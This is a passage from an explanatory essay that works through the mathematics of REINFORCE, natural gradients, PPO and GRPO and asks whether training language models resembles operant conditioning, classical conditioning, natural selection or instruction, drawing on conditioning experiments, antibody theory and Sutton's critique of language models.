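Thorndike suspected that the law of effect had a basis in single nerve cells, which would keep the connections that favoured their own life processes and weaken the others. In the 1970s the physiologist Harry Klopf proposed that neurons are hedonists, each adjusting its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls joining a project to assess this idea and being surprised to find that machine-learning researchers had mostly neglected trial and error. Many thought they were studying it when they were studying error correction. An error measures the gap between an output and a known right answer, whereas a reward only evaluates the output, without showing how to improve it.

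Ronald Williams gave networks of this kind a learning rule with a mathematical guarantee. In Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, a typical unit switches on at random, with a probability that depends on its weighted inputs, and every unit receives the same reward. Each weight then changes as follows:

change in weight = step size × (reward − baseline) × (output − probability of switching on) × input

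The output is 1 if the unit switched on and 0 if it didn't. The baseline is a number that the reward is compared with, such as the recent average reward, and can be zero. Suppose a unit with a 0.2 chance of switching on does so, and the network earns a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0 and a step size of 1, a weight whose input is 1 rises by 0.8. If the unit had stayed off and the reward had been the same, that weight would have fallen by 0.2. In both cases the unit becomes more likely to repeat what it did.

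This is close to Cross's rule. If the adjustable number is the probability itself and the step size is suitable, Williams's rule becomes "linear reward-inaction", an older method that Bloembergen and colleagues equate with Cross's.

### Deriving REINFORCE

Williams called the general method REINFORCE. It works for any system that draws its actions from adjustable probabilities:

change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

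To see why this works, start with the quantity that training should raise:

expected reward = sum over actions of (probability × reward)

The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient:

gradient of expected reward = sum over actions of (reward × gradient of probability)

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The gradient of a probability is therefore the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives:

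gradient of expected reward = sum over actions of (probability × reward × gradient of log-probability)

The right-hand side is an average over the actions the system would draw, so one drawn action gives an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. The estimate doesn't require the rewards that the other actions would have received.

Now suppose the two-answer model receives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, with a step size of 1 and no baseline. If it draws A, A's score rises by 0.8 and B's falls by 0.8, as in the labelled step, and A's probability goes from 0.20 to 0.55. If it draws B, nothing changes. Since it draws A a fifth of the time, the expected gradient raises A's score by 0.16 and lowers B's by 0.16. One step along that gradient raises A's probability from 0.20 to about 0.26.

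A baseline of 0.2, the model's average reward, changes the individual steps but not their average:

| Answer drawn | Chance | Change to A's score, no baseline | Change to A's score, baseline 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.64 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Average | | +0.16 | +0.16 |

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradients of their logarithms, weighted by how often each action occurs, cancel out. According to Williams, experiments left no doubt that a baseline tracking recent rewards can greatly speed up learning.

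In a network made entirely of random units, each unit in effect correlates its own activity with the reward and ignores how the units connect. Williams showed that one can instead limit the randomness to the outputs and use backpropagation for the rest of the network. Reward training of language models works this way. The model draws each token at random, and backpropagation calculates how every weight affected the probability of the tokens drawn. Training therefore uses trial and error to find which outputs succeed, and backpropagation to calculate how the weights should change in response.

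### Natural gradients and the replicator equation

Cross's rule changes probabilities directly, whereas REINFORCE usually changes the scores or weights behind them. For a softmax, the slope of expected reward with respect to each action's score is:

slope = probability × (action's reward − average reward)

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives this formula for learners playing a game. It looks like the replicator equation, but it gives the change in an action's score rather than in its probability. If the action is rare, the effect on its probability is smaller still. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) therefore describes ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores as a "warped" version of the replicator equation.

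The natural gradient, which measures distance by how much the probabilities change, removes the warp. With this measure, each score simply rises at a rate equal to its own reward, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. The table compares how fast A's probability starts to rise under the two methods, with a learning rate of 1:

| Probability of A | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
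|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

One natural-gradient step of size 1 raises A's score by 1 and its probability from 0.20 to 0.40. One generation of selection would change A's share by the same amount if A left about 2.7 times as many offspring as B, since 2.7 is roughly e raised to the reward of 1. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) proves this match for a softmax with a separate score for each action.

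The ordinary gradient also departs from the replicator equation when answers are equally good. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the replicator equation keeps the second twice as common as the first while both replace the wrong ones. The ordinary gradient raises the score of the more common answer faster, so the second becomes more than twice as common. To explain that, a biologist would have to assume that common types have an extra advantage.

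The choice of what to adjust matters in simpler learners too. *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) compares Cross's rule with gradient ascent directly on the action probabilities. Both rules change an action's probability according to how its expected reward compares with an average, but Cross's rule also weights each change by how often the learner takes the action.

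Other results extend the link under idealised assumptions. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that a continuous-time version of PPO, a method developers later used on language models, takes the replicator form when its estimates of each action's value are correct. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) links the replicator equation plus mutation to a softmax update that also rewards variety.

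A language model is further from the equation than these learners because its answers share weights. Making one answer to a chemistry question more likely can change the model's answers to history questions, whereas in the basic replicator equation each type's share changes only through its fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* uses the natural gradient only for the scores and ordinary backpropagation for the weights that produce them. So the equation is exact for a simple table of probabilities and an approximation at best for a large network. Even where it is exact, no answer leaves offspring, so the objection Skinner's critics raised about copying still applies.

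### From human feedback to checkable answers

In the early 2020s, the main form of reward training for language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, called the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. If the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, for example, it predicts that people would choose the first 73% of the time. The reward model then scores the language model's new answers. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022.

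InstructGPT used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017. PPO adds two main features to REINFORCE. The first is a critic, a network that supplies the baseline by predicting the reward from the text so far. The second is a limit on how far a batch of answers can move the model, which lets developers use the same batch for several updates. With a typical limit of 20%, an above-average answer whose probability started at 0.20 stops contributing to the updates once its probability passes 0.24. A below-average answer that started at 0.80 stops contributing once it falls below 0.64.

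For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so developers don't need a reward model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, introduced a simpler method for such tasks in 2024, called GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. It drops the critic and works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
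4. An update like PPO's makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the two-answer model answers ten times and gets two right. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each A has an advantage of 2 and each B an advantage of −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the average step then raises A's score by 0.4 instead of 0.16, which raises A's probability to about 0.36. If all ten answers are wrong, which happens about 11% of the time, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

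In January 2025 DeepSeek reported using GRPO to train R1-Zero. The reward training used automatic checks on answers and their format, and no human-written solutions. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Alibaba used GRPO for its Qwen3 models later that year. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes a modified GRPO that covers reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use reinforcement learning but publish much less about their update rules.

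### The case for operant conditioning

These methods fit Skinner's definition closely. The model produces an answer that nobody supplied, and the consequence that follows makes answers of that class more or less frequent. The model also learns to respond differently to different prompts, as a pigeon learns to peck under a green light and not under a red one.

Thorndike described learning as "selecting and connecting", and Barto quotes the phrase to explain how reinforcement learning differs from plain search. Both try alternatives and favour those that do well, but reinforcement learning also links successful actions to the situations in which they worked. Barto adds that evolutionary algorithms typically don't form these links the way reinforcement learning does. In this respect, reward training is more like conditioning than natural selection.

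Skinner also held that rewards change the person instead of leaving a record for the person to look up. REINFORCE fits this account closely. Williams emphasised that it climbs the gradient of expected reward without estimating that gradient or storing the information needed to do so. Training likewise changes a language model's weights without leaving it a list of the scores its answers earned.

Bush and Mosteller applied their model to rats and dogs, Cross's rule is a version of that model, and REINFORCE includes the same kind of rule as a special case. If a rat in a maze that follows such a rule counts as a case of operant conditioning, it would be odd to say that a network following a more general form of the rule does not.

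### Where the comparison strains

Thorndike relied on what he called the "utter hunger" of his cats. His dogs, which he kept less hungry, made weaker efforts to escape. A full animal may not work for food, but a language model has nothing like hunger, so it can't become full. It usually doesn't receive the score as an input, because the training program multiplies a gradient by it instead. Thorndike's definition is therefore hard to apply, since it identifies a satisfying state by how the animal treats it, and a model can't approach or avoid a score it doesn't receive. Skinner's definition requires only that the consequence change how often the behaviour occurs, so it covers a learner without hunger or feelings.

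A conditioned animal also keeps learning, so a rat eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so a user's praise can affect the rest of the conversation but leaves no lasting habit unless it becomes data for later training. Conditioning is therefore comparable to the training run, while a model in use is more like an animal that has kept its habits but can't form lasting new ones.

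The timing of a reward matters less in training a language model than in training an animal. Thorndike thought that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button if the door opened a second later, but would almost certainly never learn if it opened 500 seconds later. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of an answer, whether the token came just before the end or thousands of tokens earlier. If the final answer is right, even a mistaken step that the model later corrected becomes more likely. Williams described the same problem in REINFORCE, which spreads credit or blame evenly over all past times and learns especially slowly as a result. Over many answers, though, tokens that are equally common in good and bad ones tend to gain nothing. Animals also get accidental credit, and the main difference is that theirs fades as the delay before the reward grows. Skinner reported in 1948 that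 pigeons fed at regular intervals, whatever they did, often came to repeat some movement they had happened to make before the food arrived.

The penalty for departing from the original model is harder to reconcile with the law of effect. If a correct answer has become ten times as likely as it was in the original model, a penalty strength of 0.1 subtracts about 0.23 from its reward, however useful the answer is. A rat loses no reward for abandoning its old habits. The closest parallel may be a finding that Keller and Marian Breland published in 1961. Raccoons that had learned to put coins in a container began rubbing them together instead, as if washing food. But the raccoons were returning to instinctive behavior, whereas in reward training the developer sets the penalty and can remove it. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty, so it isn't essential to the method.

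Baselines change what counts as a reward. An answer that scores 0.5 becomes more likely if the average score is 0.2 and less likely if it is 0.8. The effect of food or praise on an animal can also depend on comparison. In 1942 Leo Crespi reported that rats switched from a large reward to a small one ran more slowly than rats that had only received the small one. GRPO compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question, while PPO compares it with a critic's prediction. The critic learns by reducing its prediction errors and never chooses an answer, so the law of effect doesn't describe how it learns.

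## Learning by prediction and classical conditioning

Animals also learn about events they do not cause. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that regularly preceded food, although the food arrived whatever they did. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) gives the example of a person who hears a bell and then feels a puff of air in the eye. The puff makes the person blink by reflex, and after several pairings the person blinks as soon as the bell rings. The puff comes whether or not the person blinks early.

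The critic in PPO, which only predicts rewards, learns much as an animal does in classical conditioning. The same may be true of pretraining, since the model's prediction does not change the next token of the text. If so, asking whether training is Darwinian or Skinnerian leaves out the kind of learning that pretraining most resembles.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how each pairing changes the association between a cue and an outcome:

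change in association = learning rate × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, each cue has a number called its association, and the predicted outcome is the sum of the associations of the cues present. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Summary* explains that learning depends on surprise, so an animal that predicts the outcome perfectly learns nothing from it. Suppose food counts as 1, no food counts as 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. If food follows a tone three times, the tone's association rises from 0 to 0.20, then to 0.36, then to 0.49. With a single cue, this is the same arithmetic as Bush and Mosteller's rule for rewarded responses, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule also adds up the associations of several cues and doesn't require the animal to respond.

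The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published almost the same rule in 1960, as a way to train simple networks. It comes from gradient descent on the squared error:

prediction = sum over inputs of (weight × input)

loss = ½ × (actual − predicted)²

By the chain rule, the slope of this loss for each weight is −(actual − predicted) × input. Gradient descent subtracts the slope, which gives:

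change in weight = learning rate × (actual − predicted) × input

The Widrow-Hoff rule becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule when each input is 1 if its cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that the two rules are nearly identical.

The labelled step in the two-answer model has the same form. Its loss is a logarithm instead of a square, but each score still changed by the target minus the predicted probability. Under plain SGD, every token of pretraining text changes the weights in a language model's last layer by this formula.

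### Blocking

The sum over cues explains an effect that Leon Kamin found in rats in the late 1960s. Suppose an animal hears a tone before food 20 times, which brings the tone's association to 0.988. The experimenter then adds a light, so that the tone and the light come on together before the food. The prediction is already 0.988, the error is only 0.012, and the light gains almost nothing. A second animal that starts with the tone and light together learns much more about the light:

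| Light's association | After 1 joint trial | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone trained first | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| No earlier training | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Psychologists call this blocking, because the tone blocks learning about the light. A basic Hebbian rule depends only on how often the light and the food occur together, which is the same for both animals, so it would predict no difference between them. Blocking is therefore good evidence that animals learn from prediction errors, as networks trained by gradient descent do.

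The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't explain everything about conditioning. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment in which rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime. Some then drank unsweetened lime, while others drank sweetened lime. The first group later showed a stronger preference for orange, as if they had worked out that the sweetness must have come from the orange. Under the rule, the orange's association couldn't have changed while the rats were drinking lime, because its input was 0. Rescorla himself later compared conditioned animals to scientists identifying the cause of a phenomenon, in a 1988 remark quoted in Mueller and Palmer's *Blueprints of the Mind*.

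The rule also treats each trial as a single event and ignores timing. Sutton and Barto proposed a replacement that learns from moment to moment:

error = reward now + γ × current prediction − previous prediction

γ is usually a little below 1, and they used 0.95. If a tone already predicts food with a strength of 1 and a new light comes on just before the tone, the error when the tone starts is 0.95. The light therefore gains strength before any food arrives. PPO's critic often learns in a similar way, because a language model's reward may come only at the end of a long answer. Pretraining doesn't need this method, since the correct token is available for every prediction.

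### Humean creatures

Dennett's Tower goes straight from creatures that adapt only by natural selection to Skinnerian creatures, which learn by trial and error. Godfrey-Smith adds a level between them for "Humean creatures", which learn correlations without trial and error. He names them after the philosopher David Hume, who thought ideas that occur together come to prompt one another.

To show that this is a separate ability, Godfrey-Smith imagines an animal that can't tell good outcomes from bad ones. It could still learn that one event comes before another, and so improve the timing of an evolved response. But it couldn't learn to press a lever for food. It might learn that food follows a press, but this would give it no reason to press again.

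A 2013 survey of learning in invertebrates supports the proposed order. Researchers have found classical conditioning in most major groups of animals with a left and a right side, including a nematode worm with only 302 neurons. Reports of learning from consequences are more scattered. The survey lists them for bees, crabs and crickets, but not for spiders or wasps, which can learn by classical conditioning. On this evidence, every animal that learns from consequences also learns by classical conditioning, but the reverse isn't true.

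Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that the evidence is only suggestive, because a missing report may mean that nobody ran the right experiment. The biologist Björn Brembs doubts the distinction itself. Most experiments on learning from consequences can also be described as the animal learning that the experience of pressing a lever predicts food. The imaginary animal is a good answer to this, because a prediction about lever pressing doesn't explain why an animal presses the lever. Something else has to connect the prediction to the action.

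If Godfrey-Smith is right, natural selection first produced a way of learning that isn't itself a form of selection. Dennett could still say that this way of learning has generate-and-test somewhere in its history, but not that every improvement within a lifetime comes from trying variants. Dennett (2018) attributed to Darwin the view that something like Humean association, suitably expanded, could lead from fish to humans. He then said that Skinner held this view too, with operant conditioning "all the way up". This conflates association with operant conditioning, which Godfrey-Smith treats as separate kinds of learning.

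### Where pretraining fits

Pretraining resembles Humean learning in that the model doesn't have to try anything and its predictions don't affect what comes next. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.6 for the last word. The training program still supplies "Paris" and continues with the text as written.

REINFORCE with a baseline also computes a prediction error, because it compares the reward with an expected reward, so a prediction error isn't enough to make learning Humean. But REINFORCE then changes the weights according to which action the model took, and pretraining has no action to strengthen.

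The comparison is less simple once pretraining is over. A dog that predicts food salivates, which it could do before conditioning, but a language model's prediction of the next token is also its output. A program can generate text by repeatedly drawing a token from the predicted probabilities and feeding it back into the model, so a model that learns to predict new sentences also learns to produce them.

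Godfrey-Smith uses an example from the psychologist Alex Taylor, in which an animal that has seen fruit fall in the wind may expect fruit the next time the wind blows. If the animal learns only by classical conditioning, it won't start shaking the tree. But a language model that has learned to predict stories about hungry people may write "shake the tree", and a robot connected to it could carry out the instruction. A programmer has supplied the link from prediction to action that the animal lacked. So pretraining can be a Humean process and still produce a system that does more than a Humean creature could.

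### Networks with hidden layers

The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes a network with one layer of adjustable weights, while a language model has many layers. LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks* explains that the early trainable networks, including Widrow and Hoff's, had no hidden units (units between the input and the output). The lack of hidden units limits what these networks can learn.

Suppose food follows a tone alone or a light alone, but never the two together. Rabbits can learn this kind of pattern, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule can't reproduce it because it adds the two associations. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, the squared error is smallest when each association is ⅓. The rule then predicts ⅓ for either cue alone and ⅔ for both together, so its prediction is highest on the trials without food. Adding a separate cue for "tone and light together" fixes this, but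 somebody has to choose that cue, whereas a network with a hidden layer can learn one.

Backpropagation extends the Widrow-Hoff rule to multilayer networks. Widrow and Lehr, in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, note that engineers developed the two methods independently, but that they can be related in hindsight. Backpropagation starts with the same error at the output and carries it back to the earlier weights. The Rescorla-Wagner rule therefore closely matches how the last layer learns, but does not explain how the earlier layers come to represent useful combinations of cues.

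Even without hidden layers, similar equations don't guarantee similar behaviour. Dawson (2008) compared the Rescorla-Wagner model with the perceptron, an early network with a single trainable layer. The two are formally equivalent, but they can predict different results for conditioning experiments because their algorithms differ in detail.

### Learning from other people's trial and error

People usually write text to achieve some goal, whereas the bell in Pavlov's experiments had none. A program on a website may be the tenth version its author tried. A model that learns to predict the program benefits from the author's nine failed attempts without having to make them itself.

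Godfrey-Smith has another category for this, "mimetic creatures", which copy what others do. He discusses a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers in which some animals learn by trial and error and others copy. Suppose the right behaviour brings a benefit of 10 and learning it by trial and error takes away 4, so a learner ends up with 6. A rare copier gets nearly 10, because almost everyone around it has learned the right behaviour. Copiers therefore spread. But the environment sometimes changes, and as copiers become more common, they more often copy outdated behaviour from one another, until they also average 6. The population is then no better off than when everyone learned by trial and error.

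Pretraining fits this category well, and under the model, systems trained largely on the output of other systems may be at risk. But the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that much imitation comes from ordinary associative learning applied to other animals' behaviour. If so, a pretrained system can be both Humean, because it learns by association, and mimetic, because it learns from others' behaviour.

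### Sutton's objection to language models

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks this dependence on other people is a serious weakness. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things and seeing the consequences, while language models learn what a person did in a given situation. According to Sutton, language models have no goal, because predicting a token doesn't change the world, and nothing tells them whether what they say is right. A user's reply also doesn't surprise them in any way that changes their weights.

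Patel replied that a model trained on next-token prediction does predict what comes next, and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, and so an action, whereas a real prediction would be about how the world responds. Patel's description fits pretraining, where the model can't influence the next token and the text shows what it was. Sutton's fits a model in use, where the token is something the model does and there may be no correct answer to compare it with. His complaint about missing feedback is therefore much stronger for a model in use than for pretraining.

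*Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025) also describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The mathematics partly supports this. If the two-answer model were rewarded for matching the text, its average REINFORCE update would point in the same direction as the labelled step but be only a fifth as large, because the model samples A a fifth of the time. Pretraining takes the full step every time without sampling an answer, so it is less like trial and error than this description suggests.

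On goals, Patel pointed to models trained with reward to solve olympiad mathematics problems. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal in some sense, but said that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. This concession limits the charge that a model has no goal to models that have had only pretraining.

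They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to the trial and error and prediction that humans share with other animals. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that the skilful use of language makes up about a quarter of intelligence.

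Sutton argued there that no animal learns by supervised learning, meaning from examples of the correct output, because nobody shows an animal how to twitch its muscles. A child can hear the word "Paris" but has to discover which mouth movements produce it. But in earlier work, from 1987, Sutton and Barto related classical conditioning to supervised learning, with the reflex supplying the desired response. A puff of air to the eye does produce an example of the right muscle movement, though only because the blink reflex had already evolved.

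In a 2025 post that MarketNews republished, Andrej Karpathy agrees with Sutton that supervised learning is almost absent in animals, but still defends pretraining as preparation for reinforcement learning. Pretraining works for language models partly because the token in the training text is the same token that the model has to produce, so the child's problem with "Paris" doesn't arise.

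## The case that gradient descent is neither

When a training text supplies the word "Paris", the model doesn't have to find the right answer by trying others. Biologists call this kind of change instruction, because information about the correct result directs it. In selection, variants already exist and the environment favours some of them. The distinction comes from a dispute about antibodies, in which the instruction theory was rejected. Natural selection and operant conditioning both need variation before consequences can act, so if a gradient step is instruction, training on labelled data is neither Darwinian selection nor Skinnerian reinforcement.

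### Antibodies: moulded or picked out

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign substance, called its antigen. Early in the twentieth century, Karl Landsteiner discovered that animals can make antibodies against artificial chemicals that neither they nor their ancestors had ever encountered. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, compares the fit between antibody and antigen to a key in a lock. Genes could hardly hold a design for every possible antibody, so many immunologists concluded that the antigen itself determined the antibody's shape.

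In the chemist Linus Pauling's 1940 version, the antigen was a template. The antibody folded around it into a matching shape and kept that shape after the antigen had gone. All antibodies could therefore be the same chain of amino acids, folded differently. The biologist Gerald Edelman told Web of Stories that the theory was "simple, elegant" but wrong.

In *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955), Niels Jerne proposed that the blood already contains antibodies of many shapes. An antigen binds to the ones that happen to fit, and the body makes more of those. Two years later, Macfarlane Burnet applied the idea to cells instead of molecules. In his theory, each cell makes one type of antibody and has a matching site on its surface. When an antigen binds to that site, the cell multiplies, and its descendants release the antibody. In *Four Ways from Universal to Particular*,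 Ellerman (2014) quotes an estimate that a human makes at least 10¹⁵ different antibody molecules before meeting any antigen.

The template theory collapsed once biologists understood how cells make proteins. Antibodies differ in their amino acid sequences, and an antigen cannot dictate a sequence because there is no route from the required shape back to the sequence that would produce it. In *Genes and Antibodies*, Lederberg (1959) discusses a colleague who accepted that antigens cannot dictate sequences and inferred that all antibodies must share one sequence. Lederberg replied that this limit might count against instruction instead.

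### From antibodies to brains

Jerne extended the contrast to learning in 1967. According to *The Nature of Consciousness*, he wondered whether the environment selects useful concepts from those the brain already has, much as Socrates thought that people learn by recalling what they already know.

The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a theory of this kind in which the growing brain first produces too many connections, and activity then stabilises some and eliminates others. *The neural basis of cognitive development* (Quartz and Sejnowski, 1997) quotes a 1989 paper in which Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene deny that activity creates new connections. On this view, growth directed by experience would be the brain's equivalent of Lamarckian evolution, in which organisms pass on changes acquired during their lives.

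Edelman proposed that every selective system needs a way to generate diverse variants, a way to test them, and a way to amplify the successful ones. In his theory of the brain, the variants are groups of neurons that respond to the same signal but have different internal wiring. Experience strengthens the groups that respond best.

Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was unconvinced by Edelman's theory that the brain learns by selecting groups of neurons. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) reprints parts of his argument. Crick allowed that strengthening connections could be called selection, but said that this "would describe almost all theories of neural nets". He objected more strongly to the selection of groups. In one of Edelman's simulations, the groups emerged from "an initial confused mass of connections",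 so Crick suggested calling the process "group formation". His objection also applies to artificial networks if training creates a new circuit instead of selecting one that already existed.

Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory is selectionist in the broad sense of the Price equation but not Darwinian, because groups of neurons don't reproduce. They also note that the equation's second term, which covers changes in transmission, can include "externally imposed instructed changes". A gradient step falls under this term when the population is a single network.

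Quartz and Sejnowski offered a constructivist alternative, in which activity guides the growth of new structure. Selectionists had relied on a 1986 study of rhesus monkeys, which found that the density of synapses (connections between neurons) peaked at two to four months and then fell sharply. A larger study in 1994 found that density in the prefrontal cortex peaked at about two months and didn't start to fall until puberty. Brain volume grows during those years, so a steady density means the brain is adding synapses.

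In a reply, Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (1997) argued that the same data fit overlapping rounds of overproduction and pruning. Synapse counts can't rule this out, because density could stay steady while thousands of connections form and disappear. The data are evidence against a single early burst of growth followed by pruning, but they don't show that experience directs the growth. To show that, researchers would have to find new connections forming mainly where they help, before any pruning.

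### The argument, premise by premise

*Selection Type Theories* (Darden and Cain, 1989) describes what these theories have in common. Each starts with a set of individuals that differ in some property. The individuals then interact with an environment where that property causes some to do better than others. Dark moths on soot-covered trees, for example, escape the birds that catch pale ones. The individuals that do better don't have to reproduce, since amplification or reinforcement is enough. This makes the definition looser than Lewontin's and easier for a single network to meet. Instructive theories, by contrast, "lack the set of variants prior to interaction with the environment", and so avoid the waste of making variants that fail.

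The argument that gradient descent is instruction can be set out as follows:

1. Selection needs variants that exist before the test.
2. Backpropagation computes the step from the error of one set of weights, before anyone has tried another.
3. The step discards no rival set of weights.
4. The direction of the step comes from information about the correct output.
5. Therefore the step is instructed, not selected.

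The argument needs the fourth premise, which people often leave out, because some changes are neither selected nor instructed. Darden and Cain give the example of bacteria that start making the enzymes to digest lactose when lactose appears. The lactose only switches on genes that the bacteria already have, though biologists once took the change for adaptation.

Four cases show how the premises work:

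| Case | Variants before the test? | What gives the change its direction? | Do rivals lose out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | yes, a vast range | which existing cells bind to the antigen | yes, other cells don't multiply |
| Randomly perturbed weights | yes, the mutants | which mutants have a lower loss | yes, the breeder discards some |
| Backpropagation on labelled data | no, one set of weights | the label and the chain rule | no |
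| Lamarckian variation | not necessarily | the organism's needs or habits | not necessarily |

The breeder who trained the two-answer model with coin tosses also needed the label to calculate the loss, but used it only to score finished mutants. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) explains that backpropagation uses the label, or target output, to work out the change to the weights. The same label can therefore serve either selection or instruction, depending on how the procedure uses it.

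Backpropagation also has a way to work back from the desired output, which the template theory lacked. Every link between a network's weights and its output is a known formula, so the chain rule can be used to work out which way to change each weight. The label contains only the answer, but the weights get a kind of instruction about how to produce it, at least for one small step. An essay in The New York Review of Books remarked that neural networks are "always instructed what to do", though not how to do it, which is true of the label but not of what backpropagation computes from it.

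Selection requires comparing one variant with another. A critic might reply that the network is a variant and that computing its error is a test, but this test doesn't compare the network with any other. Similarly, a tailor who tries a jacket on a customer and then takes in the sleeves has tested the jacket without choosing among jackets.

Lamarck thought animals change through the use or disuse of their organs and that their offspring inherit the changes. Training looks partly Lamarckian, because each step starts from the weights the last step left. But exercise strengthens whatever an animal uses most, whereas the labelled step weakened B, the answer the model favoured.

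A process can also combine directed variation with selection. If each of the breeder's coins lands the helpful way three times out of four, the average mutant raises A's score by 0.05 before any test. Discarding the mutants whose loss went up raises the average gain to 0.06, so the bias accounts for most of the improvement. With fair coins, the whole improvement of 0.033 came from discarding. If the coins always landed the helpful way, every mutant would have a loss of 1.45, and the breeder would have nothing to discard.

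It therefore seems reasonable to count biased variation as selection, as Arthur does, when the bias is modest. But a labelled gradient step is the extreme case, in which all the improvement comes from the bias.

### Variants inside the network

Some writers look for the missing variants among a network's random initial weights. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes these weights as an abundant pool of patterns and argues that gradient descent amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the rest. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) gives a similar account and calls the process a "highly directed selection mechanism". *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) also treats gradient descent as selection among initial patterns, but it contrasts gradients, which it calls "strongly informative signals",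 with the variation and selection in developing organisms.

This seriously challenges the claim that no variants exist before the test. Even the two-answer model seems to meet Edelman's three requirements. It starts with two answers, computes a probability for each, and then makes A more likely and B less likely.

But whether the step counts as selection depends on what the variants are. Both answers existed before the step, so it can be described as selecting between them. The new score of 0.8 for A didn't exist until the calculation produced it. In the chapter *The Immune System*, Cziko quotes Jerne's view that an animal can be stimulated to make an antibody only if it has already made some of the same kind. By that standard, the change to the weights is instruction, even if the change to the answers looks like selection. The same is true of a large network, except where training leaves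 an initial pattern almost intact and only gives it more influence.

The case for "neither" is strongest for pretraining and other training in which the feedback supplies the correct output. It is weaker for reward training, where the feedback only evaluates an output and the model learns through trial and error combined with backpropagation.

### Did selection produce the instructions?

Cziko defends a universal selection theory, which traces every case of fit, from spiders' webs to scientific theories, to variation and selection. He distinguishes existing fit from the ability to produce new fit, and argues that this ability is itself a remarkable piece of design that needs explaining. Backpropagation has this ability, since it can fit a network to faces, chess positions or French grammar. Even if each training step is instruction rather than selection, a selectionist can ask how such an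 effective method arose.

The psychologist Donald Campbell, on whose work Cziko draws, claimed that procedures that save a learner from trial and error must themselves have come from trial and error. He also claimed that such a procedure still involves trial and error at some level whenever it runs.

The claim about origins is plausible, since backpropagation is one of Dennett's cranes and trial and error played a part in its history. *The Design of Adaptive Systems* (Frank, 1997) describes a biological case with two levels. Honeybee scouts search for flowers partly at random, and the bees that find good patches dance to recruit others, so visits to those patches multiply. Natural selection also acts on the genes that influence how the colony searches and recruits. Here the colony's learning is also a form of selection, but that doesn't follow from its having evolved, since natural selection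 also produced the lens of the eye, which focuses light by bending it.

The claim about how the procedure runs is harder to defend. A selectionist can point out that a gradient describes only the slope at the current weights. Suppose the loss is the square of a single weight. If the weight is now 1, the slope is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.8 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64. With a learning rate of 1.2, it moves to −1.4 and the loss rises to 1.96. The slope is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell that the second step is too long. It also isn't enough to tell whether a much better set of weights lies beyond a region of higher loss.

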